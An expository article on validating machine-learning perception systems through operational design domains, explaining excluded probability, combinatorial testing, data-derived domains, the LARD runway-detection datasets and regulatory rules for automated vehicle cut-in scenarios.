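# Using domain expertise to narrow the inputs an AI system must be validated on

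## Why no system can be tested on every input

Engineers who build a machine that acts on camera images or sensor readings, such as a self-driving car, have to show that it behaves well before it is used in public. The most direct proof would be to test every input the machine could ever receive, but there are too many. Engineers therefore use domain expertise, meaning what people know about where the machine will work and the job it will do there, to decide which inputs to test. For example, they don't need to test a self-driving bus on snow if it will only run in Singapore.

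The *input space* of a system is every input it can technically accept, such as every combination of pixel values. Designers choose part of that space, called the *validated set*, and either test the system there or prove that it behaves well there. The *excluded probability* is the chance that an input in actual use falls outside the validated set.

Even a simple image classification problem has an enormous number of possible inputs. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have long used to try out image classifiers, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each of the 784 pixels takes one of 256 grey levels, which makes 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, give this count as the reason nobody can run a network on every possible image. A computer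 that had processed a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^26. For a one-megapixel colour camera, the number of possible images has more than seven million digits, and a car combines its cameras with other sensors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, concludes that nobody can feasibly collect data for every combination of camera image and laser distance readings.

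Almost all of these inputs are noise. *SINVAD* (2020), a paper on generating test images, points out that a random greyscale image of MNIST's size usually looks more like static than like a digit. A designer who could describe the tiny share of images that matter would have far less to check.

Valid inputs are hard to describe, and ordinary software offers little help with this. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares a neural network with a function that computes square roots. The programmer can give that function a precondition, a check that runs first and raises an error if the number is negative. A neural network has no such check and will process any input that has the right quantity of numbers in the right arrangement. A typical classifier assigns a probability to each category on its list, and the probabilities must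 add up to one, so a classifier that lists only animals will name an animal even when shown a car.

A programmer also cannot simply write the missing precondition. Checking that a number is not negative takes one line of code, but checking that a picture contains an animal is close to the problem the network was trained to solve. The National Academies report makes the same point about cars in images, and adds that the training examples are the specification for a learned component. Such a specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples gets a response between their labels. Some learning methods make this smoothness hard to achieve.

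### Testing, verification and validation

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and measuring what it does. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. *Outline* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for a proposed standard, takes its definitions of both terms from ISO 9000, the international standard on quality management, and treats testing as one method of evaluation among many. The National Academies describe verification as checking whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation as checking whether they built the right system. Suppose a contract calls for a detector that finds 99.9% of the stop signs in a set of daylight photographs. A detector that does so passes verification, but it may well fail validation if the cars that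 use it also drive at night.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. In its August 2026 notice on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still inviting comments on what the words should mean. Neural network researchers mostly use "verification" more narrowly, to mean a mathematical proof that no input in a given region leads to a wrong output.

Developers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a test set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), the machine-learning researchers Goodfellow and Papernot explain why this gives no guarantee. They repeat the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark about software, that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They observe that a test which finds *n* failing inputs shows that at least *n*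 exist, but someone responsible for safety needs an upper limit on the number.

This is right about the number of failing inputs, but a random sample can put an upper limit on how often a system fails, provided the sample resembles the inputs the system will meet. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector that may miss at most 2 in 1,000 stop signs on public streets in Germany. If 100,000 test images fairly represent those streets, fewer than 149 misses are enough to establish the target with 99.99% confidence. That limit applies only to the usual mix of German streets. Goodfellow and Papernot make the same reservation about statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind such limits. It normally covers only "naturally occurring" inputs from the same source as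 the training data, so the limits are not guaranteed to hold when an attacker picks the input.

In 2017, formal proof could not yet replace testing. The available methods could prove that a model gave the same label to every image in a small neighbourhood around a given image. The earliest of these methods had worked only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. Goodfellow and Papernot identified two problems that faster computers would not solve. First, nobody can list all the images whose neighbourhoods need checking, because nobody can imagine every future natural input. Second, the neighbourhoods were small and somewhat arbitrary. Researchers chose them mainly because people agree that a tiny change to an image does not change its correct label. Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that verification first requires someone to define the set of legal inputs, which are the ones the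 model ought to classify correctly.

The tools have since grown far more capable, but that requirement has not changed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list benchmark networks of up to 138 million parameters but still call neural network verification an open problem. Many of the competition's tasks still consist of one image and a small permitted change. In one benchmark, each of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph may rise or fall by one step out of 255. A proof for one such photograph covers roughly 10^1466 of the approximately 10^7398 possible images, far more than any test could, but it does not establish which photographs to start from. For large models, NIST's outline describes formal verification as "not generally achievable", and the National Academies conclude that verification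 has to rely on testing.

### Excluding, grouping and weighting

Domain knowledge can shrink the job in three ways.

A designer can exclude inputs that will not occur. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes a network that predicts cancer risk from a patient's age and the percentage of close relatives who have died of cancer. The network will produce a figure for a 1,000-year-old with 110% of close relatives dead from cancer, but no analysis needs to cover that input because no such patient can exist.

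Grouping means treating many inputs as equivalent and checking a few from each group. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, groups the situations a driverless train may meet by the type of signal, its state, and whether its distance is short, medium or long. Two signals of the same type and state at slightly different distances then count as one case. Testers justify this with the uniformity hypothesis, which holds that any two members of a group are equally suited to reveal a given error. Wiesbrock adapts the hypothesis to learned systems by asking designers to keep splitting groups until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. Zhang and Wiklicky group images by their raw numbers, merging pixels and grey levels until the 10^1888 images fall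 into 65,536 (2^16) cells.

Weighting keeps every input but gives some more influence on the result, either because they are common or because a mistake on them would be dangerous. A test set with nine cats for every dog will overstate the performance of a classifier that is better at cats, unless the tester corrects for how often each animal appears. The National Academies want much lower error rates in the scenarios where an error does the most harm. The correct weights are rarely known. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) notes that any measured failure rate depends on the unknown mix of critical and harmless inputs, and so only approximates the rate in operation.

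Weighting, grouping and excluding inputs can each go wrong in a different way, which affects how much trust each deserves. Bad weights distort the overall score, but the test results remain, so someone with better figures can recompute it. A bad group is worse, because testers credit a pass on one input to others that would have failed. A wrong exclusion leaves the excluded inputs with no test results, and the test report will show no sign of the mistake.

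### How much risk the excluded inputs carry

A short piece of probability shows what an exclusion costs. Write D for the validated set and F for a failure. Every input in use lies either inside D or outside it, so the overall chance of failure splits into two parts:

P(F) = P(F | D) P(D) + P(F | not D) P(not D)

P(F | D) is the failure rate inside the validated set, which testing or proof can address. P(not D) is the excluded probability. P(F | not D), the failure rate on excluded inputs, is usually unknown. But no probability exceeds one, so replacing both P(D) and P(F | not D) by one gives a ceiling:

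P(F) ≤ P(F | D) + P(not D)

Narrowing can work because the formula weights each input by how often it occurs. Nearly all of the 10^1888 greyscale images have practically no chance of coming out of a scanner. A validated set can omit them and still contain almost everything the system will receive, even though the set is a tiny fraction of the input space.

Problems arise when the excluded inputs are merely uncommon. Suppose a system fails on one in a million inputs inside D, one input in a thousand falls outside D, and the system fails on half of those. Inputs inside D contribute about 0.000001 to the overall chance of failure. Inputs outside D contribute 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, about 500 times as much. Overall, the system fails on about one input in 2,000, although its designers can truthfully report a failure rate of one in a million on the inputs they checked.

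Making the system a thousand times more reliable inside D would reduce the overall failure rate by only about 0.2%, while halving the excluded probability would cut it nearly in half. For the two parts to contribute equally, the excluded probability would have to fall to about one in 500,000. Showing that by observation at 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million independent, representative inputs, with no excluded input among them. Independence is hard to achieve for a vehicle. One in a thousand is 3.6 seconds in every hour of driving, and those seconds will tend to occur together in a single unusual situation, so a million consecutive video frames hold much less information than a million separate scenes.

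Narrowing D can make a system look safer than it is. A designer whose car does badly in heavy rain can lower the failure rate over D by excluding heavy rain from it. This makes the car safer only if the operator then keeps it parked in heavy rain, so that P(not D) stays small. If the car drives anyway, the same risk now falls under the term for inputs outside D, which people mostly don't measure.

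Kläs and colleagues use the same split, except that they keep the factor P(D). They set the failure rate outside the intended scope to one, because infinitely many inputs lie outside it and nobody can test them representatively. That is surely too pessimistic for most systems, since a stop-sign detector built for German streets would not fail on every sign in France, but any lower figure would be hard to defend. In their example, the out-of-scope probability is 0.0005, which uses up a quarter of the permitted 0.002 and leaves 0.0015 for errors on German streets.

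The basis for the 0.0005 figure is weaker. The example draws on records of where a fleet of cars has been and how often traffic signs have changed in the past, but Kläs and colleagues say that statistics alone will usually not settle the figure, so experts have to supply part of it. The estimate also rises over time as sign designs and streets change. The National Academies find a similar gap in detectors for unfamiliar inputs, whose validity rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. All of this assumes that inputs arrive by chance. A low probability of inputs outside D, measured in normal traffic, offers no reassurance against an attacker who deliberately looks for them.

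Some exclusions are easier to enforce than others. Kläs and colleagues suppose that half of the out-of-scope cases are cars that have left Germany and that a satellite position check catches 99% of those, which removes nearly half of the excluded term. For more advanced detectors, which judge whether an image resembles the test data, they know of no defensible detection rate, because nobody has a representative collection of everything outside the scope. The limits of a car's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is supposed to work, also vary in how easily they can be checked. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car built for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside its stated conditions. If the car were in China, a map would be enough to show that it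 was out of scope, but if someone had put the sign up in Hamburg, the car would have to recognize the problem from its cameras alone.

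## Writing down the conditions a system will meet

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is supposed to work. The term comes from SAE J3016, in which the engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. The conditions include weather, place, time of day and the road features that must be present or absent. "Dry roads in Phoenix, in daylight, below 70 km/h" is an ODD, but an imprecise one, because two engineers could disagree about whether a road with one puddle counts as dry. Before anyone can test a system against an ODD, experts have to list the factors that matter, give each a measurable range, rule out impossible combinations, and translate the result into properties of the sensor data.

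Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), sort the factors for an aircraft into three groups. Environmental factors, such as rain, dust and scene brightness, lie outside the aircraft. Operational factors include altitude, speed and the angles at which the aircraft flies. System health factors cover whether the system must still work with a failed sensor or a worn part. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), observe that the list of factors could be infinite, depending on the level of detail, and that designers usually limit it to situations a human could deal with.

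Each factor then needs a measurable range. For example, "good light" might become at least 500 lux (Rabe, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, 2026). Some factors also need a distribution, meaning how often each value occurs. Cappi and colleagues point out that Toulouse and Montreal have different weather, so their airports need separate distributions.

A list of ranges allows any value of one factor to occur with any value of the others, but only some of these combinations occur in practice. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the factors and their ranges the taxonomy of the ODD, and the relations between factors its ontology. One of its examples is that a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed. If the tyres can supply at most 7 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a car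 at speed v cannot follow a curve with a radius below v²/7, which is 14 m at 10 m/s and 129 m at 30 m/s. Testing a car on a 20 m bend at 30 m/s would therefore be wasted effort.

Other combinations are impossible for less solid reasons. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off system whose permitted ranges include an airspeed of zero and an altitude of 15,000 feet. An aircraft cannot be at both limits at once, because no runway is that high. Rabe writes such exclusions as logical conditions, for example that a two-lane stretch of highway has no room for a crossing car. Unlike the limit on turning, which follows from physics and will hold anywhere, the highway rule depends on how a country builds its roads, and some American highways have side roads that cross them at the same level.

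The last step is hardest for a camera, because the network receives only pixel values, none of them labelled "rain". Cappi and colleagues began with the set of all images that could occur during a landing, which they describe as infinite and unusable, and narrowed it in two ways. First, they used geometry to turn limits on the aircraft's position and angle into limits on where the runway can appear in the image and how large it looks. If a camera's focal length is f pixels, an object X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears about f·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image. Second, they asked domain experts which visual features identify a runway. Some are essential, such as the four-sided outline and the main markings; some are helpful but optional, such as a control tower; and others should make no difference, such as the colour of the surrounding fields.

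Weather has no such formula, so Cappi and colleagues suggest describing it by ranges of image brightness and contrast, backed by some rationale. This loses information, because mist and a dirty lens can both lower an image's contrast. A contrast range wide enough to include the permitted mist will also unintentionally include some images taken through a dirty lens.

### What the standards contribute

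SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) but gives no procedure for specifying one. The British specification BSI PAS 1883 and the later international standard ISO 34503 provide a taxonomy, so that two companies describing the same road use the same headings. ISO 34503 also separates the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions the system may meet. According to Cappi and colleagues, nobody can fully specify the target domain. Designers are supposed to bring the ODD as close to it as they can and make sure the system switches off outside the ODD. The excluded probability comes from the gap between the ODD and the target domain.

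ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough, for example when a camera cannot cope with glare. It adopts SAE's concept of an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a system is designed to operate in, but Rabe finds that the standard lacks explicit support for managing datasets. OpenODD, from the automotive standards association ASAM, is a machine-readable language for writing ODDs, so that software can check whether a driving scenario lies inside one.

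In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) borrowed SAE's definition but applies it to the AI component, where SAE applies it to the driving system. An industry standard called ED-324/ARP6983, still unpublished when Cappi and colleagues wrote, goes further by requiring engineers to derive the component's ODD from the aircraft's and then state requirements for the data. The dataset must cover the whole ODD, match the specified distributions, have accurate labels and come from a suitable source, a requirement that matters a great deal when the data come from a simulator.

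### A worked example: finding a runway

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is an open dataset for training and testing neural networks that find the runway in images from a camera in an aircraft's nose. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version, and *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised both the images and the operational design domain (ODD). The new version has about 110,000 images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. Because software places the camera, its position and angle are known for every image, so the ODD can be specified numerically.

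| Limit | First LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the runway threshold | 5,256 m before to 152 m past | 6,000 m to 280 m before |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to +4° | −3° to +3° |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | −1.8° to −5.2° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Yaw (nose left or right of the runway's heading) | −10° to +10° | −24° to +24° beyond 2,500 m, then −18.5° to +18.5° |
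| Roll (bank) | −10° to +10° | −30° to +30° beyond 4,500 m, −15° to +15° down to 2,500 m, then −10° to +10° |

The threshold is the line at the start of the landing surface. The first version's distances are converted to this reference point, because Ducoffe and colleagues measured from the aiming point, 300 m further along the runway. By those figures, the closest permitted positions were over the runway, with its near edge behind the aircraft, but the same ODD required the whole runway to be visible. The new near limit of 280 m removes this contradiction and also excludes the last moments before touchdown. On the usual descent of about three degrees, an aircraft 280 m from the threshold is roughly 30 m above the runway.

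The far limit depends more on the camera than on flying. Bougacha and colleagues chose images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels so that a runway is still recognizable at 6,000 m. With the 60-degree field of view in their example file, the focal length is about 887 pixels, so a runway 45 m wide covers about seven of the 1,024 columns at that distance (887 × 45/6,000). From much further away, neither a person nor a network could reliably pick out the runway.

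The lateral limit removes aircraft that are not lined up with the runway. Three degrees allows about 314 m to either side at 6,000 m and 15 m at the near limit. The vertical limit removes approaches that are much too shallow or too steep. It also removes some legitimate ones, such as the standard 5.5-degree descent into London City Airport.

Yaw depends mostly on wind, because pilots point the nose into a crosswind to stay on the centreline. At 140 knots, a 25-knot crosswind requires about 10 degrees of yaw, which was the first version's limit. The new limit of 24 degrees would correspond to a 57-knot crosswind, stronger than airliners normally land in, so crosswind would put hardly any real approach outside it. The limit may have more to do with the camera's field of view. When an aircraft is at both the yaw and lateral limits, the threshold is 27 degrees off the centre of the image, just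 inside the 30 degrees that the camera covers on each side. The pitch limits similarly keep the runway away from the top and bottom of the frame. The roll limits allow turns towards the runway while the aircraft is still several kilometres out, but exclude steep banking close to the ground.

The revision narrows only the lateral angle and leaves every other angular range at least as wide as before, though Bougacha and colleagues describe it as a tightening of the approach cone. The ODD has clear ranges but very little ontology, since distance is the only factor that restricts another. Within a distance band, the generator draws each value independently and uniformly, so some images will show combinations of bank, yaw and position that few pilots would fly.

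Three further limits concern the scene. The runway must have the striped threshold marking that pilots call the piano keys, which excludes smaller runways with other markings. The airports come from the 300 busiest in the world, less 40 whose satellite pictures were too poor. The scene must be in daylight and clear weather. This last limit is the most questionable, because it came from the image generator. Google Earth Studio, the only generator used for the first version, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Cappi and colleagues judged that this was not critical and wrote the restriction into the ODD for the whole landing system. Flight simulators later made these conditions possible, but LARD 2.0 keeps the restriction because some of its other sources still cannot produce them, and Bougacha and colleagues wanted to compare the sources. The first LARD paper offers a partial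 defence, that most landing accidents to non-commercial aeroplanes happen in good weather, but aircraft also fly in bad weather.

The first version had a larger gap. Bougacha and colleagues describe it as covering only airports with one runway, while airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. For an airliner, the excluded probability would have been at least 0.8, even without counting weather or darkness.

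A dataset can also contain images outside its own ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 training images from the first LARD against the published ranges and found that only 7,868 (about 64%) fell within them. This is probably because the generator added bell-shaped random variation to the middle of each range without limiting the results to that range.

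LARD 2.0 deals with the edges of the ODD more carefully. An aircraft on the boundary may be inside the ODD in one virtual globe and outside it in another, because the globes place the same runway a few metres apart. Bougacha and colleagues therefore added an "Extended ODD" for cases that exceed a limit but stay within twice its value. They trained one detector only on runways inside the ODD and another on runways from both sets. At its best score, the first detector found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the Extended ODD, or 57%, and the second found 95%. The first detector still worked beyond the boundary, but it was much less dependable there. Inside the strict ODD, the second had a lower average precision (a combined score for finding runways and avoiding false detections, where 1 is perfect), at 0.63 against 0.70. Most of that difference arose because the strict score counts a correct detection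 in the Extended ODD as a mistake. When the scoring stopped penalizing those detections, the second detector scored slightly higher than the first. These results are a good argument for training somewhat beyond the limits of the ODD.

### Dividing the domain into cells

Even a narrow ODD contains infinitely many positions, so testers group them into cells. The three distance bands in LARD 2.0 are such cells, with ten images per band for every runway. The car industry commonly uses the classification tree method, which Wiesbrock recommends for covering an ODD systematically. Testers split each factor into a few classes, such as dry, wet, icy and snowy roads, and choose one class from every factor to form a test case.

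The number of cells grows very quickly as factors are added. Ten factors with four values each make 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about two years to test at one a minute.

Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each factor appear at least once with every value of every other factor. Ten four-valued factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. One test covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 16 tests are needed. NIST calls a table of tests that meets the pairwise requirement a covering array, and mathematicians have worked out the smallest possible size for many small cases. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) includes the case of seven four-valued factors, which need 21 tests, so ten factors need at least 21.

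Twenty-eight tests are enough. For five four-valued factors, there is a table of 16 tests in which every pair of values from any two factors occurs exactly once. Two copies of it side by side give ten columns. They cover every pair of values for any two columns except a column and its own copy, which always hold the same value. Twelve more tests cover the missing pairs. In each, the first five columns all hold one value and the last five all hold a different one, and there are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to choose the two values. The total is 16 + 12 = 28, so "a few dozen" is right, about 37,000 times fewer than the full set.

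If a table includes a test that pairs snow with a temperature of 35 °C, nobody can run that test, and the other 44 pairs it was supposed to cover go untested too. Testers therefore need a table that excludes impossible pairs from the start. Domain experts can reduce the work further by limiting which combinations need covering. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes this approach, which is known as k-projection coverage.

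All this assumes that failures come from combinations of relatively few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), found this pattern in several kinds of software. They reasoned that if every fault needs at most n factors to trigger it, testing all combinations of n factors is practically as good as testing everything. Pairwise testing is the case n = 2. The argument also requires that each factor has only a few distinct values and that the software's behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events.

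The assumption is partly true for ordinary software. Estimates of the share of faults that pairwise tests can find range from 50% to 97%, and some faults have occurred only when four to six factors combined. Three-factor faults are already a serious gap, because 28 tests can include at most 28 of the 64 combinations of any three four-valued factors, leaving at least 56% untested. When Kuhn, Kacker and Lei compared methods for finding deadlocks in a simulated computer network, random tests did better than the same number of pairwise tests. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends using covering arrays alongside random sampling for this reason.

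Neural networks fit the assumption less well than ordinary software does. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must first divide continuous factors into a finite set of values, and nothing guarantees that the network's behaviour changes at those divisions. A faulty line of code also tends to fail every time its triggering conditions occur, whereas a network may fail on one image in a cell and succeed on the next. If it fails on 1% of the images in a cell, the tester would need 299 random images from that cell to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Pairwise coverage is an easy way to find out whether a dataset lacks images of wet roads at night, but it gives little evidence of how well the network handles them.

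### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts who write down the conditions in advance can make mistakes that operating records would have exposed. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off system with an upper speed limit of Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off, so the designers must either exclude cargo aircraft or admit that they missed a requirement. The alternative is to derive the ODD from recordings of real operation.

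Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, do this with kernels, which are smooth bumps centred on recorded points. The method has six steps:

1. Collect records of the operating conditions and label each as inside or outside the intended domain. Set some of the inside records apart for the last step.
2. Merge records that differ by less than the sensors can resolve, so that an aircraft which sat still for an hour does not count as an hour of evidence.
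3. Place a kernel on each remaining inside record. Its value is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance.
4. Set the width of each kernel from the distance to its nearest neighbour. Records in crowded regions get wide kernels that join up, and isolated ones get narrow kernels.
5. Shrink the kernels that reach too far, until every record labelled as outside has a score below a chosen limit.
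6. Choose the score that counts as "inside" so that no more than a set share of the inside records from step 1, say 10%, should fall below it.

In symbols, a kernel centred on the record a, with width wₖ for factor k, gives the condition x a value of

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((xₖ − aₖ)/wₖ)²)

and the overall score combines all N kernels:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

Two records that each contribute 0.6 give a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so several moderately close records count for more than one alone, but the score never exceeds 1. The resulting region can have holes and curved edges, which is an advantage over the convex hull, the simplest alternative. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the records, so it includes any gap in the middle.

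Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an early version of ACAS X, a system under development that helps pilots avoid collisions with other aircraft. They had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. Because they knew the true ODD for both, they could score the reconstruction on a million sample points. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD were inside it. But at the threshold from step 6, the method recovered only 59% of the points inside the true vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted space.

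These losses are far above the 10% allowance in step 6 because the allowance applies to future conditions that resemble the records, while the test points were spread more widely. The reconstructed ODD will leave out about a tenth of future flights if they resemble past ones, but it may leave out much more if traffic patterns change.

In a second test, Christensen and colleagues cut a forbidden region out of the vertical data and measured how often each method wrongly included points from it. The convex hull included 55% of the points and the kernels 4%. The kernels' share fell to about 0.6% when they were given the region's records as examples of outside points, but this required someone to know that the region was off limits and label it.

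The main weakness of deriving an ODD from data is that a recording shows where a system has been, which may include places where it should not have gone. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting ODD includes dangerous conditions found in the records and omits valid conditions missing from them, and that the method does not replace expert knowledge. The method also cannot add a factor that nobody recorded. For most projects, it seems sensible to let experts choose the factors and the outer limits, and to use recordings to find relations between factors and catch mistakes like the one about cargo aircraft.

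### Whether human descriptions fit the network

Both approaches describe conditions in terms that people chose. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, argue that this is a mistake when the component is a neural network. An engineer can build a pump for a certain temperature range and fit a thermometer to check it, and the pump's operator understands the conditions in much the same way as the designer. A network doesn't understand conditions this way, and patterns in arrays of numbers separate its easy inputs from its hard ones. Ryan and McDermid show a picture in which a widely used detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. No plausible list of weather, road and lighting conditions would have led anyone to test for that.

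Ryan and McDermid conclude that a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) would at best "plug a few more holes", and might create false confidence. They would rather examine the trained network to find out where it actually works, and then protect the system against the gaps. Their paper is a short position statement with no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible their proposal is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal patterns back into conditions that a safety engineer can use, and repeat the work whenever retraining changes the network.

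The runway data offer some support for the objection. Dario and colleagues trained a detector only on images inside the first LARD's ODD, then ran it on 2,212 test images from inside and outside the ODD, and it made an error on 20.2% of them. Their figures imply an error rate of about 20% inside the ODD and 22% outside it, so the carefully specified limits on position and angle barely separated the images the detector handled well from those it did not. However, the outside images came from the same generator, and most were probably only slightly beyond the limits, so the difference might be larger further out.

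They also altered the test images artificially. Heavy fog, which the ODD excludes, raised the error rate to 29%. The mildest level of random pixel noise, which the ODD does not mention, raised it to 32%, and the strongest level raised it to 82%. An expert who ranked these conditions by how much they trouble a pilot would probably have put fog first. Artificial fog differs from real fog, but the result is what Ryan and McDermid would predict.

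How serious this objection is depends on how the ODD is used. If the ODD only states where inputs will come from, it does not need to match the patterns the network responds to, because a failure rate measured on a representative sample holds whatever those patterns are. The objection is much stronger when testers divide the ODD into cells and count a whole cell as passed after the network handles one image from it. This assumes that the cell's boundaries match patterns the network responds to, and the figures from Dario and colleagues suggest that they may not.

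A year before Ryan and McDermid, Kaakai and colleagues offered a partial answer by defining the ODD by the data that reach the network. They give the aircraft, the AI component and the trained model separate ODDs. In their example, the component must handle take-offs from 1,300 feet below sea level, but there are too few recordings from those altitudes to train on. The model's ODD therefore starts at sea level, and something else has to handle take-offs below it. They also sort the data by how they relate to the ODD's boundary. An *edge case* has exactly one factor at its limit, an *outlier* lies outside the ODD, and an *inlier* looks normal only because of an error, such as an altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000.

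*Novelty* is the category closest to the York objection. It covers data that lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the designers had included one more factor. Kaakai and colleagues imagine an ODD that lists altitude and airspeed but omits air temperature. On a warm day, the model receives a reading of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet and gives the response that would be correct at Mach 0.225. Both readings are within limits, so nothing appears to be wrong. They propose looking harder for missing factors during development, and revising the ODD when testing or service experience reveals one.

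This works reasonably well for a system with two named inputs. But a colour image from LARD 2.0 contains more than three million numbers, and the missing factor may be a texture nobody has a word for. Kaakai and colleagues concede that novelty may be undetectable in operation, because designers who knew how to detect it would already have put it in the ODD.

Cappi and colleagues suggest a check that comes closer to what Ryan and McDermid want. After training, engineers use explanation tools to see which parts of an image led to a correct detection, and compare them with the experts' lists. If the detector relied on the colour of the fields, it has learned a feature it should not use and needs different training data. If it relied on tyre marks, the engineers have to make sure that it still finds a runway without them. Experts can also use false detections to extend their lists. For example,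 if the detector mistakes a motorway for a runway, they should have listed cars and a central barrier as signs that an object is not a runway.

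## Deciding which traffic situations are foreseeable

A car can be within its operational design domain (ODD), on a dry motorway in daylight, and still crash because another driver pulls in too close. Designers therefore have to decide which manoeuvres by other road users to test, and how extreme to make each one.

A *scenario category* describes in words a type of traffic situation, such as another car cutting in. Engineers then choose the quantities that describe it, such as the gap and the two cars' speeds, and give each a range. Picking one value from each range produces a *concrete scenario*, which they can run in a simulator or on a test track. For example, a car travelling at 24 m/s moves into the lane 20 m ahead of an automated car travelling at 30 m/s.

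*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) turns these stages into a legal procedure for fully automated vehicles that serve a set area or route, or park themselves. Manufacturers start from the ODD and list the objects in it, such as vehicles, pedestrians, animals, debris and stray shopping carts. They then list what each object might do. For example, a vehicle ahead might brake, turn or leave the lane, and a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. They match each event with a suitable response before adding numerical values. Experts can derive the scenarios by reasoning about hazards or extract them from recorded traffic.

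Manufacturers must support their numbers with evidence, such as recordings or accident records. Under the regulation, the ranges for critical scenarios should also extend beyond observed values. This is sensible because the worst cut-in in a few weeks of recordings is unlikely to be the worst a fleet will ever meet. Someone must then decide how far beyond the recordings the ranges should go.

### The legal test

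UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It was the first international regulation for a system that takes over all the driving for part of a trip. Its introduction, which MarkLines reproduces, restricts these systems to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version also limited them to 60 km/h. The central requirement is that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable."

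Developers must design and test for a situation if it is reasonably foreseeable. A crash is preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver could have avoided it, and the regulation does not require the system to avoid crashes that such a driver could not. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, point out that the regulation does not quantify either term, so a developer and an approval authority could reasonably disagree about whether the same cut-in is foreseeable or preventable.

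One way to avoid the argument is to write the limits into the law. The European Commission does this for cut-ins, using the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A fully automated vehicle has to avoid the crash if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is above a threshold. The published thresholds fit the formula

T = v/(2a) + r + s/2

where v is the closing speed, a is the strongest braking available, r is the delay before braking begins and s is the time the brakes take to reach full force. Losing a speed v at a constant rate a uses up a distance of v²/(2a), and dividing that by v gives the first term. With a = 6 m/s², r = 0.1 s and s = 0.3 s, the threshold is 0.48 s at a closing speed of 10 km/h and 1.64 s at 60 km/h. A bus with standing passengers can't brake that hard without throwing them over, so the regulation assumes 2.4 m/s²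 for it, and its threshold at 60 km/h rises to 3.63 s. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in.

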